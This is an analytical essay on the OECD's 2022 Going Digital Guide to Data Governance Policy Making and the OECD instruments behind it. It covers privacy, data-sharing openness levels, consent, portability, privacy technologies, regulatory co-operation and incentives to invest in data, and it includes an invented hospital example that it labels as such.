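# The OECD Going Digital Guide to Data Governance Policy Making (2022)

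## What the guide is and the OECD instruments behind it

The OECD's *Going Digital Guide to Data Governance Policy Making* (2022) is a handbook for government officials who write or review rules about data. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, mostly wealthy democracies, that compares national policies and agrees on common standards. The guide's core is a checklist of 13 questions that officials in any field, from health to transport, can ask about a policy. The rest of its 70 pages explain the questions, give examples from national practice and quote older OECD agreements on privacy and data sharing. Much of the guide's substance comes from those agreements, which carry more political weight than the guide itself.

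Francesca Casalini and Christian Reimsbach-Kounatze, of the OECD's science and technology directorate, drafted the guide. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved it on 27 September 2022. That committee led the project jointly with the committees on competition, health, statistics and trade, and eleven other OECD bodies took part. Business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers gave input through their advisory groups. The OECD published the guide on 14 December 2022, during a ministerial meeting on Gran Canaria. At that meeting, the OECD's *High-level Panel* (2022) launched the main results of the third phase of Going Digital, the organisation's project on digital policy. That phase ran from 2021 to 2022 and dealt with data.

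It also produced a longer companion report with a confusingly similar name, the OECD's *Going Digital to Advance Data Governance for Growth and Well-being* (2022). The companion analyses topics such as how unevenly firms use data and how statisticians might put a value on data. It gives governments only broad advice and refers them to the guide for a practical tool.

### The definition and the problem

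The OECD defines "data governance" as "diverse arrangements, including technical, policy, regulatory or institutional provisions, that affect data", from creation and collection through use and sharing to deletion. These arrangements may cross policy fields, organisations and national borders. The definition is wide enough to include a privacy statute, a clause in a contract between two firms, and the encryption software in a hospital.

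The OECD guide's breadth suits the problem it is meant to address, which is that policy approaches remain "largely siloed". Officials tend to focus on their own field and country, so a health ministry and a competition authority may make rules for the same records without much thought for each other. They learn little from other fields, miss side effects on people outside their remit, and leave others to sort out overlaps between laws. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which are tools for using data while limiting what they reveal about people or firms, are an example of a solution that spread from one setting to another. Governments long promoted them for domestic data protection, and policy makers now discuss them as a way to handle data that cross borders.

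### Two economic properties of data

Data are non-rivalrous, meaning that many people can use the same data set at once without leaving less for others. A file of bus times, for example, can serve every passenger and app maker in a city. The guide concludes that data should therefore be as open as possible, since each further use may benefit people who had no part in collecting them.

Data are also imperfectly excludable, which means that their holder cannot fully stop others from re-using them. The holder's control depends on where the data are. In a controlled environment, where technical and organisational measures admit only approved users, the holder can easily keep others out. Once a copy leaves that environment without special safeguards, the original holder loses control of it and has to rely on law enforcement and redress after the fact. The companion report describes this more precisely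 as a "spectrum of excludability".

Data sharing is difficult to govern because the same act creates both the benefit and the risk. The OECD guide describes openness as "positively correlated to both potential benefits and risks".

The argument moves a bit too quickly from non-rivalry to maximum openness, though. Two firms can use the same customer list without wearing it out, but the second may well take the first's customers, so the profit from the list can be rival even though its use is not. Casalini and Reimsbach-Kounatze concede something like this in a note saying that open data may reduce what data holders earn, and they later return to it as a problem of incentives.

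### Three tensions and thirteen questions

The guide is organised around three policy tensions. Governments have to balance openness and control while maximising trust, manage interests and regulations that overlap and may conflict, and give firms and public bodies a reason to invest in data and re-use them well. Imperfect excludability underlies the third tension as well as the first, because a firm that cannot keep rivals from using its data may not bother to collect them.

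Under each tension the checklist has a set of questions, and beside each question some suggested approaches. Five questions concern openness and control, four concern overlapping interests and four concern investment. In shortened form:

| Tension | Does the policy address... | Example of an approach |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and control | risk management and transparency? | Manage risk at every stage, without overloading people with information |
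| | the full range of degrees of openness? | Be as open as possible and as closed as necessary |
| | users' control over data? | Offer different consent models; let people move their data to another service |
| | technical and organisational safeguards? | Use access controls, privacy-enhancing technologies and intermediaries that broker sharing |
| | interoperability between organisations? | Supply documentation and data models along with the data |
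| Overlapping interests | the contributions of different stakeholders? | Map the effects on each group and consult openly |
| | co-operation between domestic agencies? | Bring privacy, competition, consumer and sector regulators together |
| | the use of contracts? | Draft model contracts and codes of conduct with industry |
| | international regulatory co-operation? | Make national frameworks work together |
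| Investment | knowledge and skills? | Find the gaps and set up support centres |
| | affordable infrastructure? | Help small firms adopt storage and analysis services |
| | competition and barriers to entry? | Assess how far data add to market power |
| | the value of data? | Support methods for valuing data, including in national accounts |

An official reads the OECD checklist across each row. For example, the row on degrees of openness begins with the question "Does the policy leverage the full spectrum of the data openness continuum?" This continuum runs from data only their holder can use to data open to everyone. The suggested approach is to design arrangements with different degrees of openness, "striving to be as open as possible and as closed as necessary". The row then refers to subsection 3.1.2, which has a longer explanation and the relevant passages from OECD agreements.

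The guide sets no scores, thresholds or duties, and it cautions that "not all questions and policy solutions will be relevant to all contexts". An official could answer yes to 13 questions and still have a poor policy, because most of the questions concern whether a policy addresses something and few concern how well. The checklist therefore seems most useful for catching omissions. It also has no rule for when a good answer to one question undermines the answer to another. For example, the guide acknowledges that interoperability requirements can make firms less willing to invest in data, but it leaves the official to settle that trade-off.

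### What an OECD Recommendation commits a country to

Most of the agreements that the guide quotes are Recommendations of the OECD Council, the organisation's decision-making body. According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), a Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Decision of the Council, which binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the countries that adhere to it, which may include non-members, are expected to do their best to put it into practice.

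Mark Thorley adds in *OECD Recommendations*, a set of slides on the research-data instrument, that practice gives these texts "great moral force" and that members that don't intend to implement one usually abstain when the Council adopts it. Adopting a Recommendation therefore suggests that a government intends to implement it, but there is no legal penalty for failing to do so.

The guide has even less standing. A committee approved it, and no country adheres to it. Its authority comes mostly from the Recommendations it quotes, especially two of them.

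### The Privacy Guidelines

The Council adopted the Privacy Guidelines on 23 September 1980, after several years of work that ended in an expert group under the Australian Michael Kirby. They were the first set of privacy principles that governments agreed internationally. They cover personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable individual, in the public and the private sector alike. Their eight basic principles are these:

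- Collection limitation: organisations collect personal data within limits, by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
- Data quality: the data are relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date.
- Purpose specification: the organisation states its purposes no later than the moment of collection. Later uses have to fulfil those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them, and the organisation has to specify each change.
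- Use limitation: there is no disclosure or use for any other purpose, except with the person's consent or by the authority of law.
- Security safeguards: reasonable measures protect the data against risks such as loss and unauthorised access.
- Openness: organisations are open about their practices and policies on personal data.
- Individual participation: people can find out whether an organisation has data about them, obtain the data in intelligible form and challenge them.
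- Accountability: the data controller, meaning the party that decides on the contents and use of the data, answers for compliance with all of the above.

The sixth principle of the Privacy Guidelines, "Openness", means that the public can learn what data an organisation holds, for what main purposes, and who is in charge of them. An organisation can satisfy it completely without sharing the data with others. The guide correctly cites the principle under transparency, but its readers could misread the term because the guide elsewhere uses "data openness" to mean ease of access, sharing and re-use.

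The Privacy Guidelines have also aimed, from the beginning, to keep privacy laws from blocking data at borders. Under them, countries should not restrict data flows to another country if that country substantially observes the Guidelines or sufficient safeguards exist.

The Council revised the text on 11 July 2013. It kept the eight principles and added privacy management programmes and notification of security breaches. The OECD reviewed the Guidelines again in its *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines* (2021), using questionnaire answers from 28 adhering countries and three others, all of which had enacted privacy legislation. The review found that large-scale data collection and artificial intelligence strained existing privacy law, but the adhering countries "overwhelmingly" saw no need to revise the Guidelines and asked for more guidance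 on applying them.

### The Data-sharing Recommendation

The Recommendation on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data dates from 6 October 2021, according to a later OECD paper that applies it to AI. The guide treats it as the foundation of the OECD's approach to data governance. It was an attempt to bring order to the OECD's existing Recommendations on access to data. The cover note to the OECD's *Draft Recommendation of the Council on Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* (2021) lists four, which the Council had adopted at different times over ten years. According to a 2019 assessment, none of the four fully reflected the good practice that the OECD's research had identified.

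Those four Recommendations remain in force as guidance for particular fields, and the guide quotes them throughout. The 2016 Recommendation on health data calls for national frameworks that make personal health data available for public-interest purposes while protecting privacy and security. The Recommendation on research data, which the Council revised in January 2021, covers access to data and related digital material from publicly funded research. The 2008 Recommendation on public-sector information makes openness the default for information held by government bodies. The 2014 Recommendation on digital government covers national strategies for digital public services and the management of data risks.

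The 2021 text covers all kinds of data and has three sections:

- The section on trust has governments involve the people concerned, co-ordinate across the whole of government and protect rights while they promote sharing.
- The section on investment and incentives concerns competitive markets for data, workable business models and a fair distribution of the benefits.
- The section on effective and responsible use covers data flows across borders, common technical standards, skills and infrastructure.

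The guide's best-known rule, in the trust section, is that governments should encourage arrangements in which data are, in the words of the OECD Recommendation, "as open as possible", so that society gets the most out of them, and "as closed as necessary" to safeguard legitimate interests. These interests include national security, law enforcement, privacy, intellectual property and ethical values such as fairness and dignity. The rule includes no method for weighing them against the benefits of access. Protective steps have to be "necessary and proportionate", but each government judges for itself what that requires, so two countries could apply the rule in good faith to the same hospital records and reach very different decisions about access.

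### Where the two instruments pull apart

The Privacy Guidelines and the Data-sharing Recommendation start from opposite presumptions. The Guidelines require a new use of personal data to be justified by compatibility with the stated purpose, the person's consent, or a law, while the Recommendation requires restrictions on data sharing to be justified.

This matters because much of the case for sharing data depends on uses that nobody planned, which an organisation could not have announced when it collected the data. The 2021 cover note gives the examples of entrepreneurs who built new services on government administrative data and anonymised phone records that helped to monitor the spread of COVID-19.

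On a strict reading the two texts are consistent, but the overlap between them is narrow. The Recommendation lists privacy among the reasons for keeping data closed, and it has a category of conditioned access, in which the terms may restrict who uses the data and for what. The Guidelines allow some use for compatible purposes and let a legislature authorise others. However, the Recommendation defines open data as data that anyone may use "for any purpose", and personal data probably could not meet that definition and still respect the purpose and use limits unless a law or the person's consent allowed it.

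Anonymising data can take it outside the Guidelines, which apply only to information about identifiable people, but this is less reliable than it was in 1980. Casalini and Reimsbach-Kounatze warn that data analytics, AI and the linking of data sets have made it easier to trace apparently anonymous data back to a person. In their introduction they also ask whether purpose specification and use limitation can still apply where collection is pervasive. They offer no rule for which of the two instruments takes priority. The closest thing to one is in the research-data Recommendation, which allows an ethics review board to decide case by case where nobody foresaw a new use and asking again for consent is impractical.

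### The declaration on government access

Neither main instrument does much to limit what the state may do with personal data held by companies. The Privacy Guidelines allow exceptions for national security and public policy, and require only that these be few and publicly known. In the 2021 review, governments said it was important and urgent to examine good practice on government access to such data. The companion report still describes the principles on government access as "ongoing work".

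That description was out of date almost immediately. On 14 December 2022, the day the guide came out, ministers and representatives of the 38 member countries and the European Union adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022). It covers access for law enforcement and national security, and its seven principles concern the legal basis for access, legitimate aims, prior approval, the handling of the data, transparency, oversight and redress. For instance, governments should not seek data to suppress dissent, and more serious intrusions should require stricter approval.

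*OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2023), a notice from Eurojust, the EU's agency for criminal justice co-operation, confirms that the declaration is not legally binding. The signatories also say the principles are drawn from their "existing laws and practices" and are subject to national law, so it is unclear whether any of them had to change anything. The practical gain is in data transfers, because signatories whose laws require safeguards before personal data go abroad undertake to count a destination country's observance of the principles in its favour. The ministers noted calls for more work on other ways authorities obtain personal data: buying commercially available data, collecting publicly available data and accepting voluntary disclosures.

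### The five-year report

Because there are no legal penalties, reporting is the main check on whether governments do what they agreed to. The Data-sharing Recommendation requires three OECD committees to report to the Council on its implementation, dissemination and continued relevance within five years of adoption, by 6 October 2026. As of early December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have published such a report.

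The committees may still have met the date, because reports of this kind go to the Council first, as documents for official use, and become public after the Council declassifies them. A delay would not be unusual, though. The 2013 revision of the Privacy Guidelines came with the same five-year term, which ended in July 2018. The responsible working party settled on a method for its review that November, and the report reached the Council in March 2021. The next report on the Privacy Guidelines is due in 2026.

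Under the 2021 cover note, the missing report was to assess the impact of the Data-sharing Recommendation and identify any need to change it. Without that report, there is no official public account of how far governments have followed the Recommendation, on which the guide is based. The guide does include examples from three OECD surveys, but they were chosen to illustrate promising approaches and are poor evidence of what the average adhering country has done.

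## How the guide balances openness, control and trust

The guide discusses its first tension at the start of its third chapter, *Cross-cutting policy tensions and objectives for data governance*. It concludes that governments should vary the degree of openness with the risk, instead of choosing between open and closed, because the economic properties of data make openness both useful and risky.

Casalini and Reimsbach-Kounatze sort the risks into three groups. Someone may use data in a way that violates privacy, intellectual property or a contract. Opening an information system to outsiders may give attackers a way in, and the damage from a breach can spread along a supply chain. Data use may also be legal but unethical, for instance because it discriminates against a social group.

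How much control a data holder keeps depends on what the guide calls the "sphere of control", the boundary within which someone can still decide how data are used. It can be technical (a person's phone), organisational (a company's computer system) or national (the territory where a government's laws apply). An OECD background paper from 2022 gives Cambridge Analytica as an example of what can happen once data leave it. Some Facebook users had agreed to academic use of their data, but the data ended up in a commercially motivated political campaign, although Facebook's terms prohibited passing data to brokers and advertising services.

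The guide takes a "risk-based approach" to deciding how open data should be. Because risk, like openness, comes in degrees, officials can tighten or loosen safeguards until the remaining risk is at a level that the people concerned have agreed to or expect. They also consider social and economic benefits and the public interest. Health data will tend to be less open than data on product maintenance, and full openness suits cases where the risks are "insignificant". The OECD's *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* (2019), an earlier study on which the guide draws heavily, similarly found no single optimal level of openness. It also warned that most organisations find risk management hard to put into practice. The guide repeats this warning and adds that it applies especially where the rights of third parties are at stake.

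### What trust adds

Most people cannot check what happens to data about them, so they have to rely on someone else to manage the risk. The OECD guide therefore calls for transparency. People should be able to learn what data an organisation collects, who receives them, for what purpose and on what conditions, and who is liable if something goes wrong. They also need redress, and the OECD Data-sharing Recommendation asks governments to try to ensure that people know of their right to it. Both are needed because a patient cannot complain that a hospital passed on her scan if she never learns of it, and learning of it helps her little if she has no remedy.

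Transparency can fail when people are given so much information that they stop reading. The Going Digital Guide suggests clearer and more standardised privacy notices, and settings that make the private option at least as easy to choose as the intrusive one.

"Maximising trust" is a slightly odd goal, though, because a reassuring privacy notice may increase trust without making anyone safer. The Data-sharing Recommendation refers to increasing the "trustworthiness" of the data ecosystem, which seems the better target.

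### The openness continuum

The 2022 version of the continuum has four levels:

- Level 0: only the data holder can access and re-use the data.
- Level 1: the holder also makes the data available to a specific outside party. For example, a customer may ask a bank to send her transaction records to a budgeting service.
- Level 2: members of a community share the data on equal terms. A community here means people or organisations with something in common, such as norms or interests, and access need not be free.
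- Level 3: the data are open to everyone, free of charge and subject at most to requirements such as naming the source.

Level 2 usually involves conditioned access, and the terms may also require particular technical controls. The terminology is a bit confusing because the Recommendation calls limits on authorised users "discriminatory", while the guide calls sharing at Level 2 non-discriminatory. Presumably the arrangement treats all members alike and discriminates only against outsiders.

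The levels differ in who gets access, which is only part of what determines the risk. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, a chapter of the 2019 study, also considers how easily data can be traced to a person and how users access the data. It borrows five states of identifiability from an international standard for cloud computing. The first is data that plainly identify someone. In the second and third, aliases replace names. The party that assigned the aliases can still reverse them in the second state, but nobody reasonably can in the third. The fourth is anonymised data, in which details such as ages are also altered, and the fifth is statistics about groups.

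These distinctions allow a data set to be at several levels at once. For example, trusted researchers might work with identified records inside a restricted environment while the public gets aggregate figures from the same records. A higher level is not always riskier, since fifty researchers who can only view records in a locked room may pose less danger than one company with its own copy.

### Legal means of control: consent and portability

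Consent lets a person decide whether an organisation may collect and use data about them, provided that the organisation explains clearly what it will do. The Going Digital Guide identifies three problems with consent. People often do not read or understand the explanation. Some businesses use "dark patterns", interface designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a cookie notice that makes accepting easier than refusing. Many valuable uses of data are also unforeseen when the data are collected.

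Some organisations deal with unforeseen uses by asking for broad consent, which covers future uses without naming them. This preserves flexibility, but people may have little idea what they agreed to, particularly when AI can infer new facts from old data. Alternatives include "dynamic" consent, which people can change as new projects come along, and consent that expires after a set period. These models help with unforeseen uses but seem likely to make information overload worse, since they ask people to decide more often. The guide concludes that consent and disclosure are probably not enough on their own. Governments may also have to require privacy protection in the design of products, or ban certain practices.

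Data portability gives a person or firm the ability to have data about them transferred, either to themselves or to another service. Schemes differ along five dimensions:

- whether they cover one sector or the whole economy
- whether firms benefit as well as individuals
- which types of data they include
- whether they are mandatory, and who enforces them
- how the transfer works

Data portability has three technical forms. In "data portability 1.0" the user downloads a file, in 2.0 the holder sends the data once, directly to another service, and in 3.0 the data flow continuously between services.

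How much control portability provides depends heavily on the type of data. The right to portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data that people typed in and, according to guidance from EU data protection authorities, data that a service observed about them, but not what the service inferred. A user can therefore take her listening history to a rival music service, but not the profile of her tastes that the first service built from it. The guide is less critical of portability than of consent, although it mentions legal uncertainty as a possible reason why portability is little used. The 2019 study added that portability may expose users to new risks. One such risk follows from the sphere of control, since a transfer generally creates a second copy in a second organisation.

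### Technical means of control

Privacy-enhancing technologies can extend the sphere of control, so that a holder still has some say over data that other people are using. The guide divides them into four classes, which the OECD also uses in its 2023 report on these technologies:

- Data obfuscation tools add random noise to data or remove identifying details. They include anonymisation and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
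- Encrypted data processing allows calculations on data that remain encrypted throughout. With homomorphic encryption, the result is encrypted too, and only the key of the original data source can unlock it.
- Federated and distributed analytics bring the analysis to the data. In federated learning, for instance, several hospitals could each process their own records and send only summary results to a central team.
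- Data accountability tools track and restrict how people use data after they have gained access, so that the limits travel with the data.

The main weakness the guide acknowledges is re-identification, the tracing of apparently anonymous data back to a person. The risk is highest with obfuscation, because it usually involves releasing the altered data. The 2022 background paper notes that full anonymisation of health data is "rarely possible", and that more detailed data tend to be both more valuable and riskier. The other classes of technology reveal less, but an approved user could still draw a harmful conclusion from a perfectly secure calculation. The guide therefore calls for binding legal obligations alongside the technology, such as an enforceable promise not to re-identify anyone.

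### Institutions that control access

Organisational measures put a person or a procedure between the data and the user. Ethics review bodies are committees that judge whether a research project is acceptable. Data sandboxes are isolated environments where outsiders can analyse data but can take out only non-sensitive results, if anything at all. In a data trust, a third party manages access and has a fiduciary duty to act in the members' interests. Data spaces are more decentralised because the data remain where they are and participants follow common standards for accessing them. The European project Gaia-X, for example, aims to develop such standards for cloud services. According to the guide, none of these measures is likely to be enough alone.

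The guide's American example of a trusted data-sharing platform is the Health Care Cost Institute, a non-profit that pools insurance claims for research. According to the guide, the insurers Aetna, Humana, Kaiser Permanente and UnitedHealthcare chose it as their trusted organisation, and before sharing data with selected researchers, it removes information about which company supplied each record.

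This was already out of date in 2022. Axios' *UnitedHealthcare stops sharing data with research group* (January 2019) reported that UnitedHealthcare and the Health Care Cost Institute had ended their partnership. Fierce Healthcare's *Payer Roundup* noted that researchers would keep access to the insurer's claims through 2022. The institute nevertheless stopped taking applications for its commercial data set because its agreements with contributors had changed, and it began building a new one. Its *Analytic Methodology 2022 V1.0*, for the 2022 cost report, lists Aetna, Humana and a new contributor, Blue Health Intelligence.

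According to the Health Care Cost Institute's *Data Access Hub*, approved researchers currently work in a secure online environment and can export only aggregate results, after a review. Representatives of the contributing companies also get 45 days to check each publication for material misrepresentation of the data. The arrangement therefore protects insurers as well as patients, and it lasts only as long as insurers want to take part. The guide likewise describes data trusts as safeguarding the interests of data holders, who in this case are the insurers, not the patients.

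### An invented example: a hospital's scans

Suppose a hospital has 200,000 chest scans and must decide whether to let outside teams use them to train a model that detects lung disease. The figures below are invented, and benefits and harms are in millions of euros. A serious leak would cause 100 million in harm, and the secure environment costs 1 million to run.

| Who may train on the scans | Benefit | Chance of a serious leak | Expected harm | Net benefit |
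|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: the hospital's own team | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Level 1: one company, with a copy | 6 | 2% | 2 | 4 |
| Level 2: 20 approved teams, with copies | 12 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Level 3: anyone | 15 | 40% | 40 | −25 |
| Level 1 in a secure environment | 5.5 | 1% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Level 2 in a secure environment | 11 | 3% | 3 | 7 |

If the hospital can only hand out copies, Level 1 is best. A secure environment lowers the benefit by making the work somewhat less convenient, but it reduces the chance of a leak so much that Level 2 becomes the best choice. It can't be used with Level 3, because data that anyone may use for any purpose can't also be confined to approved users. The guide expects controls to work in roughly this way, making more openness possible at an acceptable risk.

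The result depends heavily on numbers that the guide doesn't help to estimate. If a leak would cause 300 million in harm instead of 100 million, the hospital should admit one company to the secure environment and turn the other 19 teams away. Probably no one could confidently rule out either figure. EU data protection law has a similar problem, since it requires organisations to scale their obligations to the risks to people's rights. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, try to clarify what those risks are. The law firm VBB (2025), in its notice of the paper, lists "comprehending and assessing risk" among the difficulties.

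The choice also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the hospital would bear 20 million of the 100 million loss, in fines and lawsuits, and patients would bear the rest. If the hospital counts only its own losses, giving copies to 20 teams has a net benefit of 10 million, compared with 9.4 million for the secure environment. It would then decline to build the environment, even though building it has the larger net benefit when everyone's losses are counted. The guide's standard, the level of risk that stakeholders agree to or expect, doesn't resolve this, because patients and researchers may well expect different levels.

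Finally, suppose that 1% of the patients have refused to let outsiders use their scans. The table doesn't account for their refusal, and including their scans might improve the model slightly, so the calculation comes out in favour of including them. A law or an ethics committee would have to make the refusal binding before anyone does the calculation. Someone also has to decide whether a trained model counts as a non-sensitive result that may leave the secure environment, because it could retain details of individual scans.

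### Whether rights belong in the balance

Some legal scholars think the problem is balancing itself. *The Practical and Theoretical Problems with 'Balancing'* analyses one judgment from each of Europe's two highest courts for rights disputes and concludes that balancing changes what a right is. It argues that balancing moves human rights frameworks from their original deontological basis, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, towards a utilitarian one, on which the consequences decide. This could eventually make the frameworks redundant, the article warns. Czarnocki (2023) describes similar criticism of EU digital law, which mixes balancing with a risk-based approach much as the guide does. The hospital example partly supports this worry, because a sufficiently valuable model would justify almost any finite harm to the patients.

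Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021), writing for the digital rights group Access Now, argue in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests", and that companies that assess their own products have a reason to play down the risks. Their subject is the EU's plans for AI regulation, but they draw largely on the GDPR. The point about incentives seems largely right, and it holds even without bad faith. The hospital above could reject the safer option simply by leaving out losses that fall on other people.

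EU data protection authorities had taken a more moderate position in a statement that the chair of their joint working party, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent to the US State Department. They supported a risk-based approach but said that people keep their rights, such as those to see, correct and erase data, however low the risk is, and that principles such as purpose limitation always apply. Risk should affect only how much an organisation has to do to comply. For example, a small clinic with simple, low-risk records might not need a formal impact assessment, but its patients would have the same rights as those of a large hospital.

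The authorities also kept the organisation's own interest in using the data out of the risk assessment, and left it to a separate legal test of whether the use is legitimate. The hospital would first estimate the harm to patients without considering how useful the model might be. The guide is less strict, since it has officials consider benefits while they decide how much risk to accept.

This position still allows balancing, because the test of legitimate use is a balancing test. Under the Privacy Guidelines, a law can also override a person's refusal. The claim that rights can never be weighed against other interests therefore seems too strong, at least as a description of existing privacy rules. The narrower objection, that some rights should hold regardless of the result, is more persuasive, and the guide only partly answers it.

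The guide's best answer to this objection is its call for legally binding and enforceable obligations alongside technology, which it takes from the Data-sharing Recommendation. Such an obligation would protect a patient even if breaking it became profitable. But lawmakers may have arrived at the obligation by balancing, so it does not establish which rights should be exempt from balancing. An official using the guide could respect the objection by first ruling out uses that violate those rights and then choosing a level of openness for the rest, but the checklist does not require that order.

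Obligations also have to be enforced. The OECD background paper counted 146 countries with data protection laws, but found that enforcement was often weak and regulators often lacked independence, especially in poorer countries. Where enforcement is weak, keeping the scans in the hospital's own systems may protect patients better than a contract with the teams that receive copies.

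## How the guide handles conflicting interests and the cost of data

In the example above, the hospital alone decided who could train on its scans. Usually, though, several parties have a legal claim to the same data, and several regulators have authority over it. The guide treats the resulting conflicts as its second tension, and its third concerns who pays for the data.

### Three domains and no single owner

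The OECD guide sorts data into three domains:

- The personal domain contains data about identifiable individuals, to which privacy law applies.
- The private domain contains data that an organisation controls through intellectual property, contracts or other law, usually because it has a business interest in keeping others out.
- The public domain contains data free of such rights, which anyone may in principle use, and data in which there is a public interest.

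The same data can involve personal, commercial and public interests. Suppose a private company runs a city's buses and records each passenger's journeys through a travel card. The records are personal data, they have commercial value to the company, and the city needs them to plan its routes. A passenger's privacy rights limit how the company can use the records, but they don't give her exclusive control over them. The guide concludes that nobody has exclusive rights to personal data. It cites a 1992 Canadian case, McInerney v. MacDonald, in which the court rejected the idea that a patient owned her medical information, although it found that the doctor or clinic that compiled the records owned the physical files.

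Some governments have given the public interest a legal basis. A 2016 French law, for example, created a category called "data of general interest", which includes data from private firms that provide public services such as transport, so a bus company's records would probably qualify.

### Who contributed what

Casalini and Reimsbach-Kounatze distinguish four origins of data to work out who can claim what. The table applies these to an invented running watch, and its last column applies the EU portability right described earlier (Article 20 of the GDPR).

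| Origin | How the data arise | Example | Can the user transfer them under Article 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | The user knowingly supplies them | Age and weight | Yes |
| Observed | The device records what the user does | Heart rate and routes | Yes, according to official guidance |
| Derived | The company infers them from other data | An estimated risk of heart disease | No |
| Acquired | The company gets them from a third party | Income data from a broker | Probably not |

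Users tend to have the strongest interest in data they volunteered, and companies in data they paid to derive or acquire. Article 20 roughly follows this pattern, since it covers only personal data "provided by" the individual. It also applies only to data processed electronically on the basis of consent or a contract, so it would not normally cover records a tax office must keep by law.

A person's contribution to data is an imperfect basis for rights over them, though. A credit score is derived data that the customer did nothing to analyse, but an error in it could lead a lender to refuse her a mortgage. The Privacy Guidelines let her see and challenge data about her regardless of who created them. The four origins may therefore help decide who can take data to a competitor, but they seem a poor way to decide who can inspect or correct them.

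### Ways to reconcile the claims

The OECD guide recommends that officials consult everyone with a stake in a policy, make their interests public, and give reasons when they reject feedback. This helps bring conflicts into the open but doesn't settle them. A bus company, for example, may still refuse to share its records after a fair consultation.

National data strategies are meant to make the rules more consistent. Rules for a single sector can fit its needs closely, but when rules differ between sectors, it is harder to combine their data. A national strategy can set common aims while ministries such as health or transport work out the details. In 2022 only a few countries had put a senior official in charge of such a strategy, and several had given the job to a ministry or other body for digital affairs.

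Regulators also have to co-operate, because a policy with one purpose often affects another regulator's field. For instance, a government may introduce data portability to increase competition, but this also moves personal data between firms. Australia's competition and privacy regulators therefore worked together on its data portability scheme, the Consumer Data Right. In 2021, the United Kingdom's privacy regulator and competition authority signed a memorandum to consult each other regularly and possibly share information about investigations. They also published a joint statement on where their goals support each other and where they may conflict.

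Privacy regulators are harder to include in joint work than consumer regulators. More than 30 jurisdictions have a single agency for competition and consumer protection, but few of these agencies also handle privacy (the US Federal Trade Commission is an exception). Few countries have laws that allow privacy regulators to work with other authorities in a similar way, so much of this co-operation depends on voluntary agreements. If the regulators disagree, each still has its own legal duties.

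Firms can settle many questions by contract. However, a small firm may lack the bargaining power or legal knowledge to get fair terms, and negotiation is expensive because data is hard to price. Model contracts give both sides a reasonable starting point. Japan's economy ministry has published contract guidelines for data and AI, and Microsoft released four template agreements in 2019. Farming groups have helped write codes of conduct for the data that agricultural technology companies collect on farms.

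Model contracts probably help more with unequal knowledge than with unequal power. A farmer can use a template to spot unusual terms, but the parties are free to depart from it, and a dominant supplier can still insist on its own terms. Public buyers have more leverage. The United Kingdom has used its Data Ethics Framework to assess suppliers in one of its procurement systems, which gives firms that want the work a reason to comply.

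### Data that cross borders

When data move abroad, the conflict is between national laws. The OECD guide arranges countries' approaches by how much they restrict transfers, starting with the strictest:

- Authorities review and approve transfers case by case.
- Transfers may go ahead if safeguards are in place, such as a finding that the destination country offers adequate protection.
- Transfers need no prior conditions, but the sender is liable if someone misuses the data abroad.
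- There is no regulation of transfers, usually because the country has no privacy law at all.

This scale shows why openness is a poor goal on its own. A country can reach the most open position by doing nothing, and its citizens would then have little protection at home or abroad.

Governments and companies use four kinds of arrangement to move data between countries with different rules. Unilateral mechanisms are rules in a country's own law that allow transfers under certain conditions, as the GDPR does. Plurilateral arrangements, such as the OECD Privacy Guidelines and the Asia-Pacific Cross-Border Privacy Rules, build agreement among a group of countries. Trade and digital economy agreements commit countries to letting data flow and require them to have privacy laws. The fourth kind consists of technical standards and tools from non-governmental and private organisations. A country can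 use several of these at once, for different partners and types of data.

The arrangements do not remove the underlying differences. In an OECD survey, governments named uncertainty about privacy regimes as the main obstacle to data flows, followed by incompatibility between the regimes. The guide proposes "privacy interoperability", the ability of different regimes to work together, but acknowledges that how to achieve this in practice is "less well understood".

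### Who pays for data

Copying data costs almost nothing, but collecting, cleaning and documenting them can be expensive. According to a UK government analysis of how to value data, markets therefore struggle to find a price that covers the high cost of production and also reflects the low cost of sharing.

Requiring firms to share data can discourage them from producing it. Suppose a firm could spend €1 million on a map of road damage. It would earn €1.3 million from the map if it had exclusive use, but only €0.8 million if it had to share the map with rivals. Sharing would be worth €5 million to everyone else. Once the map exists, the government has a strong case for requiring the firm to share it, but a firm that expects this won't make the map.

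The loss is smaller when a firm would have collected the data anyway, for example if its delivery vans already record the bumps for maintenance purposes. In a note, Casalini and Reimsbach-Kounatze quote the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, who calls it a mistake to assume that lost profit always reduces the incentive to invest by the same amount. An official should therefore ask whether the firm would still collect the data under the new rule, which is harder to answer than whether it would lose money.

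Intellectual property law only partly protects data. Copyright can protect the selection or arrangement of a database's contents, but that protection doesn't extend to the contents themselves. Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret. The EU has a separate database right that protects the investment in building a database, even if nothing about the database is original.

Data access can fall between permanent exclusivity and immediate openness. The Recommendation on research data accepts that researchers may need a limited period of exclusive use, and data services can charge subscriptions or offer a free version alongside a paid one. Grants for public data archives may end long before the data stop being useful. The guide warns that valuable data can then decay or disappear, and advises governments to fund archives for as long as the data should remain available.

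### Interoperability and market power

The guide distinguishes syntactic interoperability, in which the receiving system can read the data, from semantic interoperability, in which it can also interpret them correctly. Two hospitals that can open the same spreadsheet still lack semantic interoperability if they mean different things by "admission date". A private company can provide both kinds and set a standard for a whole industry, as Google did with its format for public transport timetables.

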